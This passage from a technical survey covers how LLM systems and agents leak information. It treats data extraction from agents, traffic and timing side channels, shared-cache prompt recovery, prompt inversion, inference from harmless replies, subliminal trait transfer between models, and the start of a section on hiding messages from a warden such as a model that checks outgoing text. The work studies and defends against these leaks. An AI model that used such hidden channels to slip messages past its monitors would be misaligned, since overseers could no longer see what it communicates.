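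Label tracking misses leaks through denied calls because labels travel with the data a tool returns, and a blocked call returns no data. Chinaei's system records each denial as an event and marks the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a small test, the system stopped all three attacks, though only one used a denial to leak information. A simpler tracker stopped none. But a denial can influence a model's calls for much longer than one step. Marking every later call would cover this but increase label creep.

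Errors raise the same problem, as with the plan that stops when a medical letter lists no appointments. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends returning success and failure in the same form and continuing along the same path either way. Similarly, a file system could reply "not available" both for files that don't exist and for files the agent isn't allowed to open. However, a user who mistyped a name would then find it harder to see what went wrong.

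Vague replies also hinder honest agents. In one test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a monitor blocked 40 attempts to query a drug database without approval and told the agents what was missing. The agents obtained approval, tried again, and reached the right conclusion in all 15 trials. As a compromise, FlowSeal gives no reason for a block but explains in general terms how to request access. The block itself still carries information, since an agent that submits several drafts can see which ones pass.

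### Which outputs expose private data

How much private data an agent reveals to someone who asks for it depends partly on which of the agent's outputs that person can see. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared four test systems. Two drew on a memory of past interactions, one retrieved documents, and one called tools. The attacker posed as a user and sent 30 queries designed to extract whatever private items the system had selected for its current task. The team repeated this five times with each of five models. The ranges in the table span the least to the most leaky model.

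| What the attacker tried to extract | Queries that leaked at least one item | Queries that leaked every selected item |
|---|---|---|
| Records from memory | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents, through the answer | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Private data in the arguments of a tool call | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Private data in a tool's result, repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Giving the model more private documents did not always make complete leaks more common. When the retrieval system selected four documents instead of two, one model leaked something in every query, but it leaked the full set in only 6% of queries, down from 21%. The collection contained only five documents, and the tool system was built for the test, so these rates may not carry over to real products.

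Huang and colleagues then removed the explicit requests for private data from the queries to the tool system. The share of queries that leaked anything fell to between 0% and 7%, depending on the model and the output. Screening for suspicious requests may therefore work well against this kind of attack, but not against leaks like those in *AgentTell*, where nobody asked for anything private.

The number of leaks found also depends on how they are counted. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs and found private information in 100 of them. An automatic search for exact matches had missed 12 of those 100 because the output paraphrased or condensed the private item.

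## Measurements of encrypted traffic and response timing

Since 2024, researchers have measured how much a network eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can work out from the size and timing of encrypted packets. They made many of these measurements on commercial AI services.

### What encryption leaves visible

Connections to AI services normally use TLS, the standard encryption protocol of the web. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that modern TLS ciphers scramble data but barely change its length:

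> size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

If a server sends a whole reply at once, the eavesdropper learns little more than its total length. But most chat services stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model generates it. Each packet then holds about one token, and the packet's size reveals the token's length. If the name of a condition is a single token, the packet for "asthma" is two bytes larger than the packet for "gout". The gaps between packets also show roughly how long the model took to generate each token.

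In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues inferred token lengths from packet sizes and trained a language model to write sentences matching those lengths. According to Microsoft, this reconstructed the reply in many cases. The network company Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token, and some services send several tokens together. These measures make reconstruction harder but not necessarily impossible. *NetEcho* (2025) points out that grouped tokens still arrive at regular intervals, and that an attacker who knows how packet length relates to token length can estimate how much text each group contains.

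Timing became more informative when services adopted faster ways of generating text. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so predictable passages come out faster. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reproduces the abstracts of two papers on the resulting leak. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr (2024) inferred the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested whether an eavesdropper could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The eavesdropper was right 78% to 100% of the time with the model's randomness set low, and 24% to 99.6% at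 a higher setting, depending on the decoding method. Identifying one of 50 known prompts is far easier than working out an unknown one.

The total time a model takes to generate a reply can also reveal sensitive information. Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie (2024) found that the number of tokens in a reply can depend on a sensitive detail, such as the language of a translation or the category that a model assigns to a document. Generation time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so an eavesdropper can estimate the token count from the time, even if each token is padded.

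### Recognising a topic

Whisper Leak tries to detect whether a conversation is about one particular topic, a narrower goal than that of the attack by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it with a language model's help and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once, and inserted extra spaces in the prompts so that stored results from earlier requests would not distort the timing.

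For each reply, the researchers recorded the sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between packets. They trained three classifiers to separate the target topic from the rest: a set of decision trees, a neural network for sequences, and a small language model adapted to process sizes and times instead of words. Twenty of the 100 wordings appeared only in the test, so a classifier could not succeed just by memorising the traffic for particular wordings.

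The main score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score a little under 50% because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about the target topic. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models. (McDonald and Bar Or give the number as 17, but their table lists only 13.) Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%). Packet sizes alone were enough to detect the topic for most models, while timing alone was usually much less informative.

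The background questions were a random sample from Quora, so few would have resembled the target. The classifier learned to distinguish one narrow question from general conversation. It might do much worse at distinguishing money laundering from tax evasion, since a model may well answer questions about the legality of either in similar form and length.

### When the topic is rare

Almost nobody asks a chatbot about money laundering on a given day, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated precision for 10,000 background conversations to each one on the target topic. For OpenAI's o1-mini, they projected a precision of 10.5% at a recall of 50%. Suppose that an internet provider applies this classifier to a million background conversations and 100 about money laundering:

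| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| About money laundering | 50 | 50 |
| About something else | 426 | 999,574 |

The provider catches 50 of the 100 target conversations (50% recall). It flags 476 conversations in total, of which 50 are about money laundering (10.5% precision). The classifier wrongly flags about one background conversation in 2,350, but about nine in ten flags are wrong because background conversations are so much more common.

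For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 20%, and for eight of them it was still 100% at a recall of 50%. These figures seem to mean only that a classifier raised no false alarms in a test with about 2,343 background conversations. A single false alarm among that many would produce exactly the 10.5% for o1-mini, and 2,343 is a fifth of the 11,716 questions. The data are too thin to support the description given by Microsoft, where McDonald and Bar Or work, of a classifier that raises no false alarms.

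A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 780 would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in such a test. At that rate, the provider would correctly flag 20 of the 100 target conversations and wrongly flag about 1,280 others, for a precision of 1.5%. The true precision could be anywhere between 1.5% and nearly 100%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading their projections conservatively.

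An eavesdropper can identify a conversation topic more reliably by watching the same person for longer. Suppose the classifier catches a fifth of target conversations and wrongly flags one background conversation in 2,343. A single flag raises the probability that a conversation is about money laundering from one in 10,000 to about 4.5%. If a user has two conversations, either both about money laundering or both about something else, and the classifier flags both, the probability rises to about 96%. This assumes the errors are independent, which may not be true for a user whose ordinary questions happen to look like the target. Still, a person who returns often to a sensitive subject is much more exposed than one who asks about it once.

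### Padding, batching and decoy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds text of varying length to each token. Batching sends several tokens in one packet. Decoy packets, which the service injects at random intervals, mix false sizes and times with the real ones. The table shows the classifier's scores for GPT-4o mini, which Microsoft hosted for the padding test and OpenAI hosted for the other two.

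| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in chunks |
| Decoy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or picked GPT-4o mini because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect. In simulations, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. Decoys cut the score based on packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which already sent about 55 tokens at a time.

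Padding that leaves the attack with a score of 93% can still be useful protection, because a small drop in the score matters a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers without padding, and its projected precision was only 2.3% at a recall of 10%. McDonald and Bar Or therefore judge that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. However, their classifiers kept improving with more training data, so a well-resourced eavesdropper might do better.

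Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, a form of Lampson's masking, would protect much more strongly, but it would use more bandwidth and delay the text. A service can also send the whole reply at once. This hides the individual tokens but not the total length or how long the model took, and the user sees nothing until the reply is finished.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text of varying length, to streamed replies, and Mistral adds a similar field called "p". Some providers declined to change anything and others never replied. The scores in the main experiment predate the fixes, so they overstate the present risk for services that have added padding. Microsoft also suggests that worried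 users avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks or use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all their traffic through another company's encrypted connection.

### Caches shared between users

Another timing leak requires only an account on the same service, not access to the network. Before replying, a model computes intermediate results for every token of the prompt. Each result depends only on the text up to that token, so servers store the results in a key-value cache and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text, which makes the reply start sooner.

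*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes a lookup in which the server splits a prompt into blocks and computes an identifier for each block from its tokens and the previous block's identifier. This lets the server find the longest stored match that starts at the beginning of the prompt. The identifiers don't record who sent the text, so one customer's request can match another's.

Suppose a clinic's software sends the model long letters that are identical except for the diagnosis. An attacker who knows the template can send a version for each of 16 possible diagnoses and time the replies. A fast reply indicates that the clinic recently sent that version. If more of the text is unknown, the attacker can guess one block, confirm it, and move on to the next, which takes far fewer attempts than guessing everything at once. According to *Mirage* (2026), an attack called PromptPeek recovers prompts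 by testing possible continuations in this way. As with the package cache shared by two agents, the server also caches each guess, so the attacker can't repeat a test until the server has deleted the entry.

The attack is harder in practice. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) notes that services typically cache only long prompts, such as those over 1,024 tokens. The attacker also has to reproduce exactly everything before the secret, so one unknown name near the beginning prevents a match. Standard forms and templates are therefore at much greater risk than ordinary conversations.

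Giving each user a separate cache closes the leak, since nobody can then match anyone else's text, but it makes the server repeat work. If a thousand users of an application all send the same long instructions, the server has to process them a thousand times instead of once. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that commercial services compromise by limiting each cache to an organisation, workspace or account. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lets operators add a value called a salt to the identifiers so that only requests with the same salt can match. vLLM's developers and the hosting company Fireworks both cite timing attacks as the reason for such measures. But if the clinic serves all its patients through one account, they may still share a cache unless the clinic separates them itself.

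Researchers have looked for protection with less overhead. CacheSolidarity isolates a stored passage only after another user has reused it, which leaves some chance that an attacker's first guess succeeds. *Mirage* argues that designs which isolate only selected passages still make every honest user of those passages wait for them to be fully recomputed. Other designs keep a shared cache and disguise the fast replies. *Where the Savings Go* found that this can fail because servers process waiting requests in batches, so the time saved on one request also lets others in the queue finish sooner. Even if the service delays the reply that matched the cache, an attacker can detect the saving from the timing of another request. *Isonomy* (2026) reports a way to isolate every request at nearly the speed of full sharing, which would remove most of the reason to share.

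### The sites an agent visits

An agent's web requests cross the network even if someone runs it on their own computer, instead of using a cloud service, to keep their research questions private. TLS hides which page the agent opens but usually not the name of the site, because the computer looks up the site's address and sends the site's name before encryption begins. An internet provider that sees an agent contact a cancer charity, a hospital and a wig shop can reasonably guess the research question.

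Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, automated this guess. They gave questions to GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that averaged about 65 to 78 site visits per question. To simulate the eavesdropper, they showed GPT-4o five questions with the resulting lists of sites, then asked it to write the question behind a new list. GPT-4 scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1 on several aspects. On 20 test questions, the average was 0.77 for the kind of task, 0.74 for the kind of source and 0.52 for the subject.

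The headline claim that the attack recovers over 73% of "functional and domain knowledge" is based on the first two scores. A typical reconstruction therefore identifies the kind of help the user wanted more reliably than the subject of the request. The attack can also achieve part of its score with very little data. When the eavesdropper saw only 2% of the sites, or one or two per question, the attack still scored 0.35 for the task and 0.41 for the source. Adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve the results.

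Jeong and colleagues tested decoy questions as a defence. Adding five decoys for each real question lowered the subject score from 0.52 to 0.40, but the agent had to research six questions instead of one. Visiting fewer sites may be a better defence. The subject score also fell to 0.40 when the eavesdropper could see only a tenth of the sites. A model rated reports at that level about as useful as the originals, so most of the agent's visits had apparently added little.

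A week of research can reveal more about a user than a single question. Jeong and colleagues built 35 test personas, each with 32 traits, and inferred up to 19 traits per persona, typically 12 to 14, with a similarity score above 0.7. The best results were for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but guessing the most common answer would also do well if most personas had insurance and few were veterans. GPT-4o wrote the questions around five chosen traits per persona, and real users may mention such facts less often.

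The attack assumes that the eavesdropper can isolate the agent's session and that the user neither uses a VPN nor encrypts site names. A VPN would hide the sites from the internet provider, but the VPN company could then see them.

### Recognising which agent someone uses

Agents that run in the cloud contact websites from the provider's servers, so an eavesdropper near the user sees only the connection to the provider. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed that this connection can still reveal which agent someone is using. An agent that draws pictures, for example, sends some text, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. Padding individual tokens does little to disguise this kind of pattern.

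The AgentPrint system counts packets and bytes in short slices of time and passes the counts to a neural network. On a dataset of 7,311 conversations with 50 popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, it identified the right GPT with an F1 of 0.87. The F1 fell only to 0.85 when the data also included conversations with 166 GPTs that the system had not learned to recognise.

That second test is still much easier than real surveillance. It added only 428 unfamiliar conversations to the 7,311 familiar ones, whereas most traffic that an internet provider sees would have nothing to do with the 50 GPTs. As with money laundering, false alarms from this unrelated traffic could outnumber the correct identifications. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online during the conversation.

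They then tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they use. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. The researchers did not record these participants' traffic but had them choose the agents they would probably use from a list of 55, then added simulated identification errors. Always guessing the same three groups would have scored 67%, because 33 of the 49 participants belonged to them. The first guess is better evidence of a real signal, since it was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing the largest group.

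Teams of agents produce recognisable traffic too. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the encrypted messages between teams of two to five agents and the model they used. A classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was working on about 86% of the time from the whole team's traffic, and 67% to 78% of the time from a single agent's. Without packet sizes or data volume, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not hide the task.

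These accuracies depended on training data that closely matched the target. In some teams every agent could talk to every other, while in others a central planner relayed all messages. When the researchers trained the classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. In a separate test of whether traffic reveals which model a person is using, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. An eavesdropper would therefore have to collect new training data whenever the target's setup changed. They would also face more noise than in these experiments, where the agents used a small model on the researchers' own server and every recording belonged to one of the ten known tasks.

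## What ordinary model-written text gives away

Unlike an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic, who has to guess at a message's contents, the recipient can read the message and may learn things from it that it does not state.

### The same fact in other words

Suppose an assistant must not tell its user's colleagues that the user, Anna, is pregnant. A filter blocks any message containing "pregnant" or "pregnancy". The assistant could still write any of these sentences:

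- "Anna is expecting a baby in May."
- "Anna est enceinte."
- "Anna will be on maternity leave from April."

The filter passes all three. A longer word list would catch some of them, but no list covers every way of conveying the fact. Labels would restrict all three, whatever the wording. *PSM* (2025) tested a filter that looks for short runs of words copied from a model's hidden instructions. On some models the filter worked well against requests for an exact copy, but it did much worse against requests for a translation or a paraphrase.

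Alternatively, a second language model can compare meanings, as in FlowSeal. In *AgentLeak*'s (2026) English tests, such a judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of harmless cases. If 100 of 10,000 messages leaked something, a filter with those error rates would catch about 93 leaks but could also block up to 495 harmless messages. Those might include Anna's question about the company's parental leave policy, or news of another employee's baby.

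A system can also rewrite a sensitive answer instead of blocking it. In *Beyond Refusal* (2026), rewriting reduced the average leak rate across 13 models from 78% to 51% and lowered the usefulness score by about a tenth. Existing safety classifiers failed to detect this kind of leak.

### Clues in helpful replies

A message can also reveal a fact without stating it. If Anna's assistant replies to a dinner invitation by asking for fully cooked food and a non-alcoholic drink, the organiser may well guess that she is pregnant. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It combined 10 invented users, 10 sensitive facts and 10 routine tasks, such as booking a hotel or arranging a meal, and counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive fact.

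A second model acted as the recipient. It received only the request and the assistant's reply, and made three guesses at the user's sensitive attribute. The researchers measured how often it named the attribute, then subtracted how often it did so when the assistant had never been given the attribute.

| Model | Fact named, no privacy instruction | Fact inferred, no privacy instruction | Fact named, with instruction | Fact inferred, with instruction |
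|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

When told to protect private information, three of the assistants almost stopped naming the fact, but the rate at which the recipient model inferred it fell much less. These rates are higher than they would be for a single message, because each assistant wrote five replies per case and the case counted if any of them revealed the fact. The recipient model was also looking for a secret, which a hotel clerk may not be.

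Assistants could avoid many of these clues without becoming much less helpful. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant helping a user with diabetes ask whether the hotel room has a refrigerator, without mentioning medication. The privacy instruction lowered the share of replies that met all the user's stated needs by at most 2.3 percentage points.

### Giving a secret away by avoiding it

An instruction to protect a secret can itself cause a leak. Suppose a model is told not to reveal a one-digit code, and an outsider asks it for 50 random digits. If the model avoids the code and chooses evenly among the other nine digits, there is about a 98% chance that all nine will appear, leaving the code as the only missing digit.

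*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models leak numbers in roughly this way. The researchers told eight models to keep a number secret, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then trained small models to work out the number from answers to ordinary requests. The small models recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Opus. With Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, they never did better than chance on numbers of four or more digits.

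The more strongly a model avoided the protected value, the more it leaked. With a one-line confidentiality instruction, the attack on Opus did no better than guessing each digit, but a long, detailed policy raised the attack's accuracy to 64% per digit.

These are best-case results for the attacker, who knew the length of the number and could pick the most revealing of many requests. The effect also depends on an instruction about a particular value, since a general instruction to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid.

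Fairoze and colleagues also tried to infer facts about users' health and finances from Opus's routine writing. Their classifier detected 64% of the true facts but, judging by the reported score, also wrongly flagged about 32% of the false ones. With this false-alarm rate held to 2.4%, it detected 14% of the true facts, compared with 8% for a judge that only read the text. A recipient would therefore learn little about any one user with confidence.

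### Reconstructing the prompt

In prompt inversion, an attacker tries to recover a whole hidden prompt instead of a single fact. The attacker trains a second model on many pairs of prompts and replies, then uses it to write the prompt that probably produced a new reply. For example, a reply that gives coal as the correct answer and explains that coal takes millions of years to form was probably a response to a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources.

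John Morris and colleagues (2023) reconstructed prompts from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, and recovering one prompt could take hundreds of thousands of queries. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used only 64 ordinary replies per prompt. They recovered 21.1% of prompts word for word from Llama-2 Chat, a small open model, compared with 26.6% for the older method.

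Zhang and colleagues cared more about meaning than exact wording, because a paraphrase of an app's hidden instructions is enough to copy the app. Their reconstructions scored 96.7 out of 100 for similarity of meaning. Inexact reconstructions can also score high on this scale, though, since cruder attacks that never recovered an exact prompt still averaged 85.8.

Later methods need fewer replies. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed hidden instructions from eight replies. GPT-4o, used in place of a human judge, accepted 94.2% of the reconstructions, but only 0.4% matched the original word for word. The attack requires a copy of the target model's weights. Adding noise inside the model hindered the attack, but even a relatively balanced setting reduced the quality of the model's answers by about 8%.

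*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a prompt from a single reply. Its inversion model generates text backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. On 100 prompts of roughly 25 to 30 tokens, answered by the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, its reconstructions had a token F1 (a measure of token overlap) of 63.6, compared with 21.0 for the best version of the 2024 method trained for the paper. The reported "exact match" score of 64.8 can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those prompts would also get a perfect F1, so the share couldn't be higher than the overall F1.

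When Suhail and colleagues applied the method to replies from Llama-2, token F1 fell to 12, while similarity of meaning fell only from 86 to 84. Inversion therefore recovers the gist of a prompt much more reliably than its wording. The gist may reveal a diagnosis, but not a password. Some details are missing from the reply. Ye and colleagues point out that "3−1" and "1+1" both produce the answer "2", so nobody can tell from the answer which one the user typed.

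### Harmless answers that add up

Someone who can choose the questions can learn more by combining the answers than any one reply reveals. Suppose an assistant must not disclose which of 16 medical conditions its user has, but may answer a travel companion's questions about diet, medicine storage and walking distances. Each answer is harmless by itself, but a few of them together may leave only one condition that fits.

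Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call someone who combines answers in this way an inferential adversary. Their concern was dangerous knowledge, and in their tests this approach extracted more of it from a guarded model than a standard jailbreak did. A filter that judges each answer separately does not measure this risk, so they proposed measuring how much the attacker's belief in the forbidden answer changes:

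> leakage = *p*₁ log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct forbidden answer before the conversation, and *p*₁ is the probability afterwards. Going from one in 16 to one in four counts as 0.5 bits, and going from one in 16 to certainty counts as 4 bits. The *p*₁ in front reduces the score when the attacker remains unsure. A ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 2.9 bits, but a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.03 bits. Unlike mutual information, the measure ignores anything the attacker learns about permitted answers.

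Suppose that a safeguard limits the expected leakage of any single exchange to *ε*, whatever the attacker asks and whatever the attacker already believes (within some set of possible beliefs). Glukhov and colleagues prove that over *k* separate exchanges

> expected leakage ≤ *kε* + *D*

where *D* accounts for dependence between the exchanges. It is zero if, for example, the model's answers are deterministic. To keep the total below 1 bit over 20 exchanges, a provider would then have to limit each exchange to 0.05 bits.

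They also describe a safeguard that meets such a limit. The system gives the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply:

> *t* = *ε* / (worst-case leakage of one exchange), or 1 if that is smaller

Because the system withholds answers purely at random, an empty reply reveals nothing about the secret, unlike a refusal that depends on it. But if the worst question would leak 0.5 bits, a limit of 0.05 bits means answering only one question in ten. The system treats everyone alike, so honest users also lose nine tenths of its usefulness.

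A cleverer safeguard might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every safeguard satisfying the limit faces some trade-off, because it can be very informative only about things that differ enough from the forbidden answer. A companion who wants to pack suitable food and medicine needs information that overlaps heavily with the diagnosis, so protecting the diagnosis means withholding much of what the companion needs.

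The limit would also be hard to apply. A provider would have to estimate the worst-case leakage over every possible question, and an attacker could exceed *k* exchanges by using several accounts.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In all these cases, somebody reads the text and draws a conclusion. Text can also change a model that trains on it, even if no reader would find anything in it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

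1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. A "student", which is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

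The student often names the teacher's animal. In one comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the student named cats in 3% to 87% of its answers, depending on how they trained it.

Training a model on numbers might change its favourite animal regardless of the teacher's preference. To check this, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students whose teachers had an added preference gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

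The effect also occurs in models that don't produce text. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with two sets of outputs, one for recognising handwritten digits and one with no assigned purpose. The teacher trains only on digits. The student trains only to match the teacher's purposeless outputs when both receive random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits.

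### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain this. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, towards the trait. For small changes, this shifts its output on any input by *J*Δ_T, where *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that takes one step to reduce its squared difference from that output moves by Δ_S = *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ_T, where *η* is the step size. Comparing the two directions gives

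> Δ_S · Δ_T = *η*‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. To a first approximation, then, training the student to copy the teacher's numbers can't make it worse at what the teacher learned, and usually makes it slightly better. The argument fails if the student starts with different weights, because the direction towards the teacher then also includes all the unrelated differences between them.

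The theorem covers a single idealised training step, whereas real training takes many, and it does not give the size of the effect. Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared starting point matters by pairing versions of Pythia that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their original training data, or both.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in probability among them |
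|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates were well above chance, so a shared start is not strictly necessary. But without one, the typical effect is very small.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which affects both what it says about animals and which numbers it chooses. A student trained to copy the numbers acquires a similar shift, so it also comes to prefer cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Another model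 represents cats differently, so training it on the same numbers would not produce the corresponding shift.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attributed it to LoRA, a common training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They found that transfer peaked at medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained the whole model. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the peak disappeared and the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. Training the whole model required far more data to transfer it. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with whole-model training, so LoRA strengthens the effect but is not its only cause.

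Another result from Nief and colleagues matters more in practice. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% when tested without any. A test can therefore miss a trait that is strong in another setting.

### A channel without a sender

The teacher in these experiments only does what the user asks, and there is no sign that it is trying to influence anyone. The numbers still form a channel, because changing the teacher's instruction changes how likely it is to write each number. That is a leak under the definition of noninterference for probabilistic programs. The observer is the training process, which adjusts the student to match those probabilities.

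A filter that inspects one list at a time has little chance of detecting the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies, which removed any pattern within a list. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, which means that much of the signal was in how often the teacher produced each number across thousands of lists. In OLMo, another model, only 5% to 36% remained.

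The channel is slow, since choosing one of 16 equally likely animals conveys only four bits over 10,000 lists. But it can carry more than a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) altered the teacher's internal activity directly instead of instructing it, which made students more likely to produce specific multi-word phrases. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found similar transfer of preferences in models that process images.

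In a related effect, phantom transfer, a preference passes between models through ordinary answers, even after a filter has removed every mention of its subject, such as the United Kingdom. This also works between different kinds of model. But Feng and colleagues note that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference that human readers and model judges could often identify. Phantom transfer may therefore be more like the clues in a dinner reply than like lists of numbers.

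### From these tests to working agents

The risk arises when a developer trains a new model on text that earlier agents wrote. Teacher and student may then share a starting model, and transfer is strongest when they do. An agent that only reads another agent's numbers does not acquire its traits this way, because reading doesn't change its weights. The experiments gave the teacher one fixed preference for thousands of replies, so they don't show whether a diagnosis from a single user's conversation would pass to a student.

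Prompt inversion is also harder against a working agent. The test prompts were mostly a few sentences long, while an agent's conversation may contain whole documents and many tool results. In tests by Ye and colleagues, reconstructions generally became less accurate as prompts grew longer. An outsider who receives one email from an agent also has much less output to analyze than an attacker who can collect 64 replies to the same prompt.

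*InferPriv* comes closest to everyday use, since its assistants answered routine messages. But its users were invented, and each one's sensitive fact appeared in three of only 30 stored notes, so the fact may have been more prominent than in a real user's history. On the other hand, the model that guessed the facts knew nothing about the users beyond one exchange, while a colleague who has noticed that Anna stopped drinking wine last month would need a smaller clue.

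## Messages deliberately hidden in text

The sender of a deliberately hidden message wants one reader to understand it and everyone else to see an ordinary text. Anna's dinner reply, by contrast, accidentally hinted at her pregnancy to any reader.

### The prisoners and their warden

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) introduced the standard scenario for hidden messages. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every message, and he will stop the correspondence if he suspects a hidden plan.

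Simmons's prisoners could attach an authentication code to each message to show that the warden had not forged it. As Simmons later summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners can give up some bits of the code's protection against forgery and use them for a hidden message. With a 20-bit code, hiding a four-bit diagnosis would leave 16 bits of protection. A forger's chance of guessing a valid code would rise from about one in a million to one in 65,536, and the open message would stay the same. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message would be as hard for the warden as breaking the cipher behind the code.

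A passive warden only reads messages and tries to decide whether they hide anything, while an active warden may also change them. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's *Provably Secure Steganography* describes how postal censors in the Second World War crossed out suspicious material, such as long strings of digits, and sometimes deleted harmless sentences at random. In one story, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. For an AI agent, the warden might be a forum moderator or a second model that checks outgoing text.

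### What a passive warden can detect

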